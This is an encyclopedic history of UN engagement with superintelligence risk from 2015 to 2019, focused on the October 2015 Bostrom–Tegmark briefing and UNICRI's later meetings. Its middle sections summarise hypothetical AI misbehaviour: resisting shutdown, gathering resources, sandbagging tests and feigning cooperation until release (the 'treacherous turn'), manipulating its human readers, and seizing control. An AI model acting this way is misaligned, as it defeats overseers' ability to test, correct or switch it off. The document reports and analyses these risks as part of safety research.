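# The United Nations and Superintelligence Risk, 2015–2019

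## Superintelligence as an idea in 2015, and how the UN takes up a new risk

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed human abilities in nearly all fields. In October 2015, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark told diplomats at United Nations headquarters in New York that such machines could escape human control. Over the next four years, a UN crime research institute opened a centre for AI in The Hague, the UN's telecommunication agency held three AI summits in Geneva, and an expert commission of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, wrote on the ethics of robots and AI. Some speakers at UN meetings went much further than the UN documents that followed, partly because of the idea itself and partly because of how the UN works.

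### The basic terms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom's 2014 book. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes the definition, which covers any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it beats people only at chess.

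Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a less demanding standard than superintelligence, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. Other terms for it in this period were "human-level", "strong" and "generalized" AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that superintelligence might follow soon after AI reached this level. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that did it better than its makers could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that improvements would keep coming quickly. If each is much harder to find than the one before, the process slows down and there is no explosion.

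The control problem is the problem of making sure that an AI more capable than its makers still does what they intend. The difficulty appears even in a household machine. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own dirt container. The best way to follow the instruction is to dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up, and repeat this forever. The robot has not malfunctioned, but its owner wanted a clean floor and asked for something slightly different.

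An owner who notices a vacuum cleaner misbehaving can unplug it, but Russell and colleagues explain why this might not work on a much more capable system. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't complete the task while it is off. For similar reasons it would tend to gather resources, information and freedom of action, which are useful for almost any task. This argument assumes only that the machine is good at making decisions and that its goal is a little wrong, not that it is hostile or conscious. Researchers in 2015 were looking for designs that would accept correction or shutdown. Russell and colleagues thought such work was tractable, but presented it as research still to be done.

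An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) listed machine intelligence among the possible sources, along with advanced biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology. The case for giving such risks priority is that a catastrophe that ends humanity also removes every later generation, so even a small reduction in its probability would be worth a great deal. Bostrom conceded that nobody can assign precise probabilities to these scenarios, and that existing estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment. This uncertainty makes such risks awkward for the UN to take up when wars and epidemics are already on its agenda.

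### Where the idea stood in 2015

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* brought these arguments to a wide public in 2014. Its central claim is that people must solve the control problem before anyone builds a superintelligence, because they might not get a second attempt.

Expert opinion was divided. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts, and 170 of the 549 people they approached replied. The median respondent gave even odds that machines able to do most human professions as well as a typical person would exist by 2040, and a 75 percent chance that machines far better than people would follow within 30 years. On average, respondents put the chance of an "existential catastrophe" at 18 percent, but the groups differed. The figure was 24 percent among participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, one that Müller and Bostrom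 had organised and one they had hosted, and 8 percent among the hundred most cited AI researchers. The response rate was 65 percent for the conference participants and only 29 percent for the most cited researchers. The survey is decent evidence that serious people took the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence of what the whole field believed.

An open letter of January 2015 drew far more names. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation whose president was Tegmark, released it on 11 January (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, 2015). More than 8,000 people signed within the year, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and three leading figures in machine learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), as the letter was titled, called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and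 stated that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not use the word "superintelligence". The accompanying research paper by Russell and colleagues does, near the end, after pages on jobs, self-driving cars, privacy and software verification. A signature is therefore evidence of support for safety research, but little evidence of whether the signatory expected superintelligence.

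Russell and colleagues also reported that a panel of the main American AI association had found "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" in 2008–09, while still recommending more research on it. They replied that the probability need not be high to justify more research. A homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire, and confident predictions of impossibility have a poor record. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. This is a fair argument for a modest research budget, but it is not enough by itself for a government to decide what to do.

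The second open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". AI and robotics researchers announced it at a conference on 28 July. Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. They need nothing close to human-level intelligence, and the researchers thought them feasible "within years, not decades". Governments had met in Geneva that April for UN talks on such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Communications of the ACM (2015) reported that the AI researcher Toby Walsh hoped the letter would "help move the UN talks along".

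Superintelligence had no such forum. The computer scientist Stuart Russell joked about this in his lecture slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. He imagined a superior alien civilisation e-mailing humanity's address at the UN to warn that it would arrive in 30 to 50 years, and receiving an out-of-office reply.

### Who directs the UN bodies, and who pays

"The UN" covers bodies with quite different masters, and several of them dealt with AI after 2015.

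The General Assembly is made up of the governments of the UN's member states, of which there were 193 in 2015. Each has one vote under the United Nations Charter. Budget questions and recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority of those voting. Most other questions need a simple majority. The Assembly also approves the UN's budget and decides how much of it each state must pay.

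The Secretariat is the UN's civil service, and the Secretary-General heads it. Ban Ki-moon held the post until the end of 2016, and António Guterres took over in January 2017. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council. Member states pay for the Secretariat through the UN budget and voluntary contributions. Its staff can write papers and convene meetings on their own initiative, but they generally need a mandate from the states for large new tasks.

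The United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), a small research body, introduced the subject of superintelligence to the UN. It is part of the UN but comes under the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), which has 54 member states, rather than directly under the General Assembly. According to UNICRI's *Governing Body*, a board of trustees approves the institute's work programme and budget proposal, and reports to ECOSOC through the UN's crime commission. Seven elected trustees serve in a personal capacity. Four others sit on the board because of the office they hold, including the institute's director and a representative of Italy, the host country.

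No state has to fund UNICRI's work. ECOSOC (2023) noted the "extrabudgetary nature" of the institute's funding when it appealed to member states for voluntary support, and UNICRI (2025) described itself as "exclusively voluntary funded". This arrangement is probably as old as the institute, which grew out of a trust fund that ECOSOC requested in 1965. The *Host State Agreement* between the Kingdom of the Netherlands and the United Nations allows the Centre that UNICRI later opened in The Hague to raise funds "in any manner which it deems desirable", although the Centre needs Dutch consent to raise them inside the Netherlands.

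An institute of this kind can take up an unfamiliar subject without a vote of 193 governments, as long as its director is interested, its board agrees and someone funds the work. But its work commits no government to anything, and a programme may drift towards whatever donors want to support.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO are specialized agencies, which means they are separate organisations with their own treaties, member states and elected heads, linked to the UN by agreements. ITU, in Geneva, coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards for communication networks. Its member states direct it through a conference every four years and a smaller council between conferences. Each state chooses how much to contribute to its budget, and companies pay fees to take part in its technical work. UNESCO, in Paris, answers to an Executive Board and to a General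 Conference of its member states, which meets every two years. Its members pay compulsory contributions, and many add voluntary funding for particular projects. The UN General Assembly may examine both agencies' administrative budgets and make recommendations, but it does not run them, and the Secretary-General cannot order either one to study superintelligence.

### How a new risk moves through the system

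The UN has no fixed procedure for taking up a new risk. Usually somebody persuades one government or UN office to host a talk. An institute or agency may then start a programme and publish something. If enough governments become interested, a few of them draft a General Assembly resolution, often one requesting a report from the Secretary-General. Delegates can then use the report as a basis for negotiations the following year. Many subjects stall at one of these stages.

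Even successful efforts at the UN tend to be slow. ECOSOC's *Statute of the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute* (1989) traces UNICRI's history from a request for a trust fund in 1965 to an institute in Rome in 1968 and a permanent statute in 1989. AI was near the start of this process in 2015. Irakli Beridze, who led UNICRI's work on AI, told Global Initiative (2018) that the UN had previously "not had much involvement in AI discussions". He had an interest in presenting the institute as a pioneer, and the weapons talks in Geneva were an exception, but his remark seems right about the dangers of future AI in general.

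### What a UN document is worth

UN documents differ greatly in weight, and the best guide is to ask who had to agree to the words. In descending order:

1. A resolution. UNITAR's *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a handbook for diplomats from the UN's training institute, defines it as "the formal expression of the opinion or will" of a UN organ. Apart from decisions on payments to the UN's budgets, Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but they do give the Secretariat its instructions. The verbs need care. When the Assembly "takes note of" a report, it neither approves nor disapproves of it.
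2. A report of the Secretary-General. The Secretariat writes it, often because a resolution asked for it. It commits the Secretary-General and no government.
3. An agency's report. ITU or UNESCO staff speak for their own organisation, within its field.
4. A study by an expert commission, such as UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST). The members sit as individuals and advise. UNESCO's member states may adopt the advice, change it or leave it alone.
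5. The proceedings of a summit. These record what speakers said, in the organisers' selection, and nobody votes on them.
6. A web page about a side event. One office writes it about its own meeting, usually within days.

The order is rough, and a document's weight is different from its influence. A commission's study can supply the wording of a resolution years later, while a resolution may change nothing. A document can also carry the UN emblem without representing the UN's position. UNITAR's handbook on resolutions, for example, opens with a notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect the official views of the UN or its member states.

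A side event is a meeting that a state or a UN body organises on the margins of an official session, and it takes no decisions. The United Nations' *Guidelines for Side Events* (2025), written for one annual forum on development, places such events "outside the official programme". Delegates can agree or disagree with an invited speaker, who speaks as a guest, but they have no text to accept or reject. A warning given at a side event therefore shows that the host found it worth hearing. It becomes a UN position only when a body with the authority to do so adopts it in writing.

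A word's absence from a UN record also does not prove that nobody said it, especially when the record is near the bottom of the list. For example, UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), the institute's web page on the October 2015 side event, does not identify who gave the briefing on AI.

### Main events, 2015–2019

The dates of UNICRI's early meetings come from its own notices, including *Emerging Technologies and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015) and an invitation (2016) to a side event on terrorism and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) materials.

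| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute releases the open letter on robust and beneficial AI |
| 28 July 2015 | Researchers announce the open letter on autonomous weapons |
| 7 October 2015 | Bostrom and Tegmark brief diplomats at a side event in New York |
| 30 November 2015 | UNICRI and partners brief delegates to the chemical weapons conference in The Hague |
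| 29 September 2016 | UNICRI announces its Centre for AI and Robotics at a side event in New York |
| June 2017 | ITU holds the first AI for Good summit in Geneva |
| 7 September 2017 | The Netherlands and the UN sign the agreement on UNICRI's Centre in The Hague |
| September 2017 | COMEST completes its report on the ethics of robotics |
| May 2018 | ITU holds the second AI for Good summit |
| September 2018 | Guterres publishes a strategy on new technologies |
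| February 2019 | COMEST completes a preliminary study on the ethics of AI |
| May 2019 | ITU holds the third AI for Good summit |
| June 2019 | The Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation publishes its report |
| November 2019 | UNESCO's member states decide to prepare a recommendation on the ethics of AI |

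## The October 2015 briefing on superintelligence at UN headquarters

Bostrom and Tegmark spoke late in a long meeting about CBRN materials. Its title was "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) National Action Plans ...". Georgia's permanent mission to the UN organised it with UNICRI at UN headquarters in New York. According to UNICRI, 130 people from more than 65 countries attended.

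### The programme

A chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) national action plan sets out how a country will reduce the risks from these materials, whether from crime, accidents or natural events. Under the method described in *EU Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Risk Mitigation Centres of Excellence* (Marelli, 2017), a country first answers 300 yes-or-no questions, which help show where its defences are weak. A national team then writes a plan to address those weaknesses, with members from ministries such as health, interior and defence, and from the police, customs and intelligence services. The European Union funded the programme behind these plans, and UNICRI ran it with the European Commission. More than 50 countries belonged to it by October 2015.

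Georgia was the first country to adopt a plan with UNICRI's support, and it wanted to share its experience with others. The AI part came later, starting around 1 hour 50 minutes into the UN's webcast, according to *Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom speak about AI risk at UN*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. Tegmark (2015), in *AI safety at the United Nations*, gives starting times of 1:54:40 for his own talk and 2:14:30 for Bostrom's, so Tegmark had about 20 minutes. UNICRI's Irakli Beridze said he had chaired the meeting in *What Does the Digital Revolution Have in Store for Us?*, an interview Forbes Georgia published some years later.

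### The date

The meeting took place on 7 October, although some reports give 14 October. The later date appears in the fullest written report of the talks, by the technology site Gizmodo Australia. The Lifeboat Foundation (2015), a non-profit concerned with existential risks, repeated that date when it reposted the report on 16 October.

UNICRI dates the briefing to 7 October, as does the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. Marelli's slides give the same date beside a link to the YouTube recording, which the LessWrong post also links to. The strongest evidence is the Oxford Martin School's news item *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015), which is dated 12 October and places the event "last week", ruling out 14 October. The press probably took that date from the Future of Life Institute's website, where Tegmark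 posted the video on 14 October.

### Why the largest risks might be man-made

Gizmodo Australia reported that both speakers expected AI to bring great benefits and feared that it could quickly get out of control. It said little else about Tegmark's talk, but quoted an article he had written the year before with Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek. They argued that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

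Tegmark explained his reasoning more fully in an essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he wrote that people learned to make fire before they developed fire extinguishers and safety codes. The Future of Life Institute's *The wisdom race is heating up* adds the example of cars, which came before seat belts and driving schools. Learning from mistakes worked in these cases because no single fire or crash was big enough to stop people from learning. It is a bad strategy for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future strong AI, where the first serious mistake might also be the last, so people need to work out the safety measures in advance. The argument suits a CBRN audience, which already worried about two of the three technologies, but the written reports do not show whether Tegmark used it in New York.

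Bostrom's talk is better documented. He told the delegates that human activity threatens humanity's future over the next 100 years far more than natural disasters do. "All the really big existential risks are in the anthropogenic [human-caused] category," he said. He argued that humans have survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes, but in this century they will introduce things nobody has lived through before.

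This argument infers the natural risk of extinction from humanity's survival so far. Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion, so the true natural risk is almost certainly lower. If the risk were a tenth of a percent per century, the chance of survival would be about one in seven, so the record cannot rule out a risk of that size. The record is also slightly biased, because only a species that has survived can look back at its history.

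Even so, the record is good evidence that natural extinction risks are small over a century. It does not show that the risks from new technology are large, since a technology without a track record might be harmless. Bostrom therefore needed a separate reason to think that AI was dangerous.

### Why the obvious solutions fail

That reason was the control problem. "There are plausible scenarios in which superintelligent systems become very powerful," Bostrom told the meeting. He said the ideas for controlling them that "immediately spring to people's minds" fail on closer examination. Gizmodo Australia does not list these ideas. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) examines many of them, and the examples below come from the book, not from reports of the talk.

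Bostrom gives examples of what might happen if the makers simply tell the machine what to achieve. The most reliable way to achieve "Make us smile" might be to paralyse people's facial muscles into permanent smiles. If the makers forbid interference with facial muscles, the machine could instead stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. "Make us happy" might lead it to put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. A machine given a conscience, with the goal of avoiding guilt, might remove whatever part of itself produces guilt.

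A superintelligent machine would pursue the goal its programmers wrote down, even if they had meant something else. Bostrom accepts that the machine might understand what they meant, but this understanding would mainly help it look obedient for as long as they could still switch it off.

A modest goal does not obviously help either. A factory machine told to make at least a million paperclips would keep going after reaching a million if it reasons well about evidence, because it would never be completely certain that it had succeeded. It might have miscounted, or its memory might be faulty. Making more paperclips raises the probability of success very slightly and sacrifices nothing the machine values. If the goal is exactly a million, the machine stops making paperclips but can count them again and again, inspect each one and build more computers to check its own reasoning. Bostrom also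 considers a machine that accepts any plan with a 95 percent chance of success, but the first such plan it finds might be an extreme one.

Testing is perhaps the most appealing idea. Engineers would keep the machine in a closed environment, watch how it behaves and release it only if it is cooperative. Bostrom objects that a machine with harmful goals would also have a reason to behave well during the test, in order to be released. It might even fail some harder tests on purpose to hide its full capability. He calls the later change to harmful behaviour the "treacherous turn".

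Past experience could make this danger worse. Bostrom imagines decades in which driverless cars and military robots cause fewer accidents as they become more intelligent. People would conclude, on good evidence, that smarter machines are safer. That would stop being true once a machine could plan how to evade its overseers' control. By then, many earlier warnings would have proved false, making it harder for anyone still worried to be believed.

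Engineers can try to contain the machine by taking away its robot arms and internet connection and putting it in a metal enclosure, in case it learns to send radio signals with its own circuits. A completely isolated machine would be safe but useless, so somebody still has to read its answers, and that person can be persuaded or tricked.

Bostrom also looks at rewards and punishments. People and companies obey the law partly because others can punish them, but this works only while the others are strong enough to do so. A more ingenious scheme gives the machine a strong desire for secret number codes, which its makers hand out one at a time as long as it cooperates. The machine might doubt that its makers will keep their promises and decide that seizing the codes is safer. The makers would also have to be able to tell whether its work was really in their interest.

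Most of these failures become catastrophic only if the machine gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can stop it. If AI improved slowly, or if several systems of similar strength kept one another in check, people might have time to notice and fix a failure. Bostrom accepts that a balance of power might stop one machine from taking over, but considers this an imperfect solution that might need careful coordination. The arguments are also thought experiments about machines that pursue a single goal relentlessly, and nobody in 2015 could test them on a real superintelligence. Bostrom writes in his preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", and that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being near.

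The thought experiments support the fairly narrow claim he made in New York. They show that several sensible proposals have serious flaws, which is a good reason to study the problem before relying on any of them. The experiments do not prove that control is impossible, and he did not say it was.

### Why control has to come first

Bostrom then argued, in Gizmodo Australia's summary, that the control mechanisms have to exist before the intelligent systems do. With most technologies, engineers can run laboratory tests and small trials, release the product gradually and withdraw it if something goes wrong. With a superintelligence, good trial results are unreliable because of the treacherous turn, and a machine with a decisive advantage would not allow anyone to withdraw it.

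In the book, Bostrom separates ordinary failures from what he calls "malignant" ones. In an ordinary failure, a project runs out of money or its machine never becomes very intelligent, and this may happen many times. A malignant failure is an existential catastrophe, which leaves no chance to try again, so it can happen at most once. Only a project that has done most things right can build a machine powerful enough to cause one.

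The work should therefore start early, even if superintelligence is far away. In Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us*, Bostrom said that "we don't know how hard the problem might be", nor how much time is left. But researchers would be designing controls for a machine that nobody knows how to build. Bostrom admits this difficulty in the fable that opens his book. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl to help with its nests and to work out how to tame it later. A few sparrows stay behind to study owl-taming and soon find it very hard without an owl to practise on. Much early work on control might therefore be irrelevant to the machines that people eventually build. That limits what anyone should expect from the work, but if the first mistake could be final, it is not a reason to wait until the machines exist.

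### What Bostrom recommended

Bostrom closed by recommending that a research field be established on the foundations and technical details of the control problem, and that the best mathematicians and computer scientists be recruited to it. He also called for people who work on AI safety to collaborate closely on research with people who develop AI, and asked everyone involved to build the "common good principle" into all long-range AI projects.

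The book's principle is that superintelligence should benefit everyone and that its developers should follow "widely shared ethical ideals". A company could adopt it through a windfall clause, a promise to share with all of humanity any profits above some enormous level, such as a trillion dollars a year. The promise costs almost nothing today because hardly any company expects to reach that level. Bostrom suggests that states could similarly agree to share the excess if one country's output ever passed 90 percent of the world's.

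Bostrom prefers to agree early on the principle that whoever builds superintelligence first should share the benefits. While nobody knows who that will be, every company and country has some interest in such a rule. A clear leader would have much less reason to sign. The principle could begin as a voluntary commitment and later enter laws and treaties. Bostrom concedes that it is vague and that "pious words" will not make a dangerous technology safe.

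None of these recommendations, as Gizmodo Australia reported them, gave the UN a task. They mainly concern researchers, companies and their funders. In his book, Bostrom does mention the UN as a possible sponsor. He imagines a project in which the General Assembly represents all of humanity and a single scientist does the work. But he thinks a formal worldwide collaboration would be hard to establish until many more people took superintelligence seriously, and that it might even speed up the technology before anyone could control it.

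Some people who already worried about AI were puzzled that Bostrom had gone to the UN. One commenter on the LessWrong post wrote that "now the global elite is taking it seriously", but then qualified this, recalling that Bostrom had said before that policy could not do much for AI at this stage, except perhaps by providing more funding. Plausibly, he wanted officials to be familiar with the problem well before they had to decide anything, but he may simply have accepted an interesting invitation.

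### UNICRI's account of the meeting

UNICRI's own page on the event is mainly about the risk that people who want to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials might choose autonomous systems as "delivery mechanisms". It states that AI and autonomous robots could change "the dynamic of security" and have "considerable appeal for terrorist organisations". Cindy Smith, the institute's director, told the meeting that countries share a responsibility to prevent "the deliberate misuse of new breakthroughs". The page does not use the terms "superintelligence", "control problem" or "existential risk".

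Recent incidents supported the fear of delivery by drone. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations* (Beridze, 2016), a set of slides, cites a drone carrying radioactive material that landed on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office in April 2015. Another slide mentions drones that flew over French nuclear facilities at night between October 2014 and February 2015. An official responsible for CBRN security could act on such incidents immediately.

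Bostrom, however, warned the UN that a machine may not do what its makers want, even if everyone involved means well. In the book he distinguishes this from another problem a project's sponsor would face, which is that the people who build the machine may not do what the sponsor wants. That problem is old and has known remedies, such as background checks and independent auditors, but he says that the problem with the machine itself needs entirely new techniques. Terrorism does not quite fit either category, but it is much closer to the older problem because the danger comes from people with bad intentions.

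The accounts written soon after the meeting differ more than one would expect for a single event.

| Account | Date given for the meeting | AI speakers it names | Danger from AI or future technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICRI | 7 October | None | Terrorists and others who misuse AI and robots |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 7 October | Bostrom and Tegmark | None specified |
| Oxford Martin School | The week before 12 October | Bostrom | Misuse, and man-made existential risks |
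| Tegmark | None | Bostrom and Tegmark | "AI risk" |
| Gizmodo Australia | 14 October | Bostrom and Tegmark | Superintelligence that escapes control |

Neither of the two Oxford notices uses the word "superintelligence", so the UN was not alone in leaving it out. The Future of Humanity Institute describes the briefing as "aimed at enhancing awareness of the current and likely future capabilities" of AI and autonomous robotics, and UNICRI's page uses the same phrase. Beridze's slides attribute a very similar one to Georgia's ambassador, Kaha Imnadze, at another meeting two months later. The Institute and UNICRI probably both took the phrase from an invitation or programme written before the briefing. In that case, UNICRI's page partly describes what the organisers had planned, not what the delegates heard.

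UNICRI's staff had certainly understood the point. Beridze's slides list Tegmark and Bostrom as speakers at the General Assembly in October 2015, and one is titled "An Existential Risk?" The page also leaves some room for the subject, since the institute promises there that its new AI programme will consider risks from "potential future" technologies as well as present ones. A crime research institute had good reasons to write about terrorists, who were within its mandate and already a concern for its partners in the CBRN programme. No published document explains the choice, so this explanation is a guess, but it does not assume that anyone was deliberately hiding anything.

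### Why a CBRN meeting

Superintelligence has little to do with customs checks on radioactive material, and it reached the UN through this meeting mostly because the meeting already existed. UNICRI's *High-level Side Event at the Sixty-ninth Session of the United Nations* (2014) describes a meeting held the previous October by the same organisers under almost the same title, "CBRN National Action Plans: Meeting the Challenges of International Security". Its speakers included Ban Ki-moon's chief of staff, Susana Malcorra, and the chair of the Security Council's committee on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. The account does not mention AI. A year later the organisers had a host government, a regular audience and a proven format, and they added a new subject to the end of the title.

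Beridze also connected the two subjects. Before he joined UNICRI, he worked for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the chemical weapons ban, according to ITU's short biography, *Irakli Beridze*. UNICRI recorded that he attended a meeting in Georgia at which officials from eleven ministries and agencies began to discuss their national plan. He started UNICRI's AI programme in 2015. He is also Georgian, and he credited Georgia's mission with "big support" in organising the event. This connection probably explains why a small country's mission hosted two experts on superintelligence.

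Georgia had its own reasons to hold a meeting. Its plan for 2015 to 2019 was new, and experts from UNICRI and the US government had helped draft it. An event in New York was a good way to present the country as a model for others. Adding AI to the programme made it more interesting, with little downside for Georgia.

The CBRN setting had some advantages for Bostrom and Tegmark. People who plan for nuclear terrorism are used to thinking about unlikely, unprecedented disasters, and they usually do not need convincing that preparation is worthwhile. They also know that a technology can be both useful and dangerous. Delegates from a third of the UN's member states attended, probably many more than would have come to an event on superintelligence alone. The meeting gave the speakers a network too, since Georgia and its partners later formed a group of friendly states on CBRN risks that also took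 an interest in AI.

The CBRN setting made AI one more thing that terrorists might get hold of. CBRN security works by keeping dangerous materials away from dangerous people, and by preparing emergency services in case that fails. Restricting access, as governments do with caesium, doesn't help if the staff of a well-guarded laboratory make an honest mistake about a machine's goals. The 300 questions in the CBRN questionnaire are about what a country can already do, and no country could solve the control problem. The setting also made it easy for delegates to focus on the part about drones, which they could use, and to treat the rest as an interesting talk.

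### The UNIDIR event two days later

On 9 October another UN institute, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), held a 75-minute side event on AI at lunchtime in Room 8 of the same building. UNIDIR's invitation to delegates, *Cyber and autonomous weapons* (2015), lists three panellists: the law professor Kenneth Anderson, the philosopher Patrick Lin and Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons. Their subject was how autonomous weapons and cyber weapons might affect each other. Diplomats had been discussing the two separately, although an autonomous weapon could be very easy to hack, jam or reprogram.

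UNIDIR also asked how anyone would know that such weapons "are operating as programmed, without interference". The question shows that the two events understood the danger very differently. For UNIDIR, people lose control of a machine when an enemy breaks into it, and a machine that follows its program is safe, or at least predictable. In Bostrom's examples, the machine is dangerous because it does exactly what its program requires, without anyone interfering. UNIDIR's invitation mentions "learning machines" only to point out that they are really learning programmes, and it doesn't mention superintelligence.

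The weapons discussion was also much better established. UNIDIR had been working on autonomous weapons since 2013 and had published four papers, with support from Canada, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands. Its event in Room 8 was part of the annual session of the General Assembly's First Committee, where states negotiate resolutions on disarmament. UNRCPD's *First Committee Side Event on Cyber and Autonomous Weapons organised by UNIDIR* (2015), a notice from the UN's disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific, describes it as the first side event of the session, which had opened on 8 October. Delegates could take ideas from the event to that committee or to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, but there was no equivalent committee for the concerns Bostrom and Tegmark had raised.

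The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UNGA First Committee Side Event on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) lists the speakers at a third event, on 20 October, including Costa Rica's ambassador and Toby Walsh, one of the AI researchers behind that summer's open letter on autonomous weapons. UN headquarters hosted at least three side events on AI in two weeks. Only the first dealt with machines that might become too capable for humans to control, and the other two were about weapons.

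### Whether it was the first

Beridze has described the October 2015 event as a first for the UN, saying in the Forbes Georgia interview that "the first meeting on artificial intelligence" at the General Assembly took place in 2015. He had been more careful in 2018, telling Global Initiative that UNICRI had begun "raising a general awareness" of AI with that event.

The stronger version of the claim is wrong if autonomous weapons count as AI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that Croatia sponsored a side event on fully autonomous weapons during the First Committee's session in October 2014 (CNAS 2014). The speakers included the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams and the chief technology officer of a robotics company. "Meeting at the General Assembly" also overstates the status of the events in both years, because they were side events held around the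 Assembly's session, and the Assembly itself did not discuss AI at them.

The narrower claim that this was the first time anyone briefed diplomats at UN headquarters on superintelligence and the control problem is more plausible. No earlier briefing of that kind is known. Bostrom's book had made the subject widely known only the year before, and UNICRI's AI programme was new. But the claim is hard to prove because records of side events are thin. A search of UNICRI's website for "superintelligence" would not find even the October 2015 event.

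## UNICRI's briefings for diplomats, weapons inspectors and journalists, 2015–2017

UNICRI raised the subject of AI at six more meetings between November 2015 and February 2017. Researchers from institutes that study long-term AI risk spoke at at least three of them. UNICRI's news item on the first meeting mentions risks "of an existential nature", but its items on the later meetings do not.

| Meeting | Audience | Named speakers from institutes on long-term AI | Long-term AI risk in the organisers' material |
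|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2015, chemical weapons conference, The Hague | About 80 delegates | Niel Bowerman | The control problem and "existential" risks |
| 7 December 2015, Group of Friends, New York | Diplomats | None known | None known |
| 23–24 March 2016, media course, The Hague | Media professionals and international officials from nearly 30 countries | Niel Bowerman | None |
| 29 September 2016, General Assembly side event, New York | More than 120 delegates | None | None |
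| 28 November 2016, chemical weapons conference, The Hague | Conference delegates | None | One slide |
| 6–7 February 2017, workshop, Cambridge | Journalists, academics, officials and companies from 20 countries | Kyle Scott and Stephen Cave | An advertised session |

### The chemical weapons conference, November 2015

The member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention meet every year in The Hague. Alongside the 2015 conference, UNICRI briefed delegates together with the OPCW and the Hague Security Delta (HSD), a Dutch network of security companies, public bodies and research institutes.

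Most speakers treated AI as equipment. The OPCW's deputy head, Hamid Ali Rao, said that autonomous machines could help to detect chemicals in places too dangerous for inspectors. Carl Mayers, from a British defence laboratory, described ever smaller drones, and a Dutch drone pilot asked what a terrorist could do with one. Jonathan Forman, the OPCW's science adviser, covered clinical trials, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. In *Developments in Science and Technology*, Forman (2015) also asked whether humans or machines should make decisions, but he treated this as a practical matter of carrying out the treaty.

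Niel Bowerman of the Future of Humanity Institute spoke about human-level AI. He said that people disagree about how far away it is, but that "the control problem needs to be solved before the capability problem" (HSD, 2015). Bostrom had argued for the same order in New York. But most of the people who make machines more capable do not work on control, and nobody in 2015 could hold back capability research until control research caught up. HSD's report contains no proposal for how governments might do so.

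UNICRI did not mention superintelligence on its page about the October briefing. Less than eight weeks later, it wrote in its report on the meeting in The Hague that progress towards "Artificial Super-Intelligence" or AGI might create "societal risks of an existential nature". The warning follows a passage on criminals and terrorists. UNICRI did not attribute it to a named speaker or explain how the harm would come about, and "societal" risks could mean something much milder than extinction. But UNICRI's staff were clearly willing to publish the idea, so the institute's crime mandate cannot fully explain why they left it out in October.

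The organisers had also wanted a critic on the programme. The preliminary programme, HSD's *Conference of States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2015), allots ten minutes to someone from the Future of Life Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute and another ten to Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, who had yet to confirm. HSD's report does not list Sharkey among the speakers, and he first appears at a UNICRI meeting the following March.

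### The Group of Friends and the course for journalists

At the UN, a "group of friends" is an informal circle of states that promote a subject together. Georgia, Morocco and the Philippines founded one on CBRN risks, and it had 14 members by October 2016. The only known evidence that AI came up at its meeting of 7 December 2015 is a slide from a year later, on which Beridze quoted a remark by Georgia's ambassador about raising awareness of the technology. UNICRI left the meeting out of its list of past AI activities. AI may have taken up only a few sentences of the discussion.

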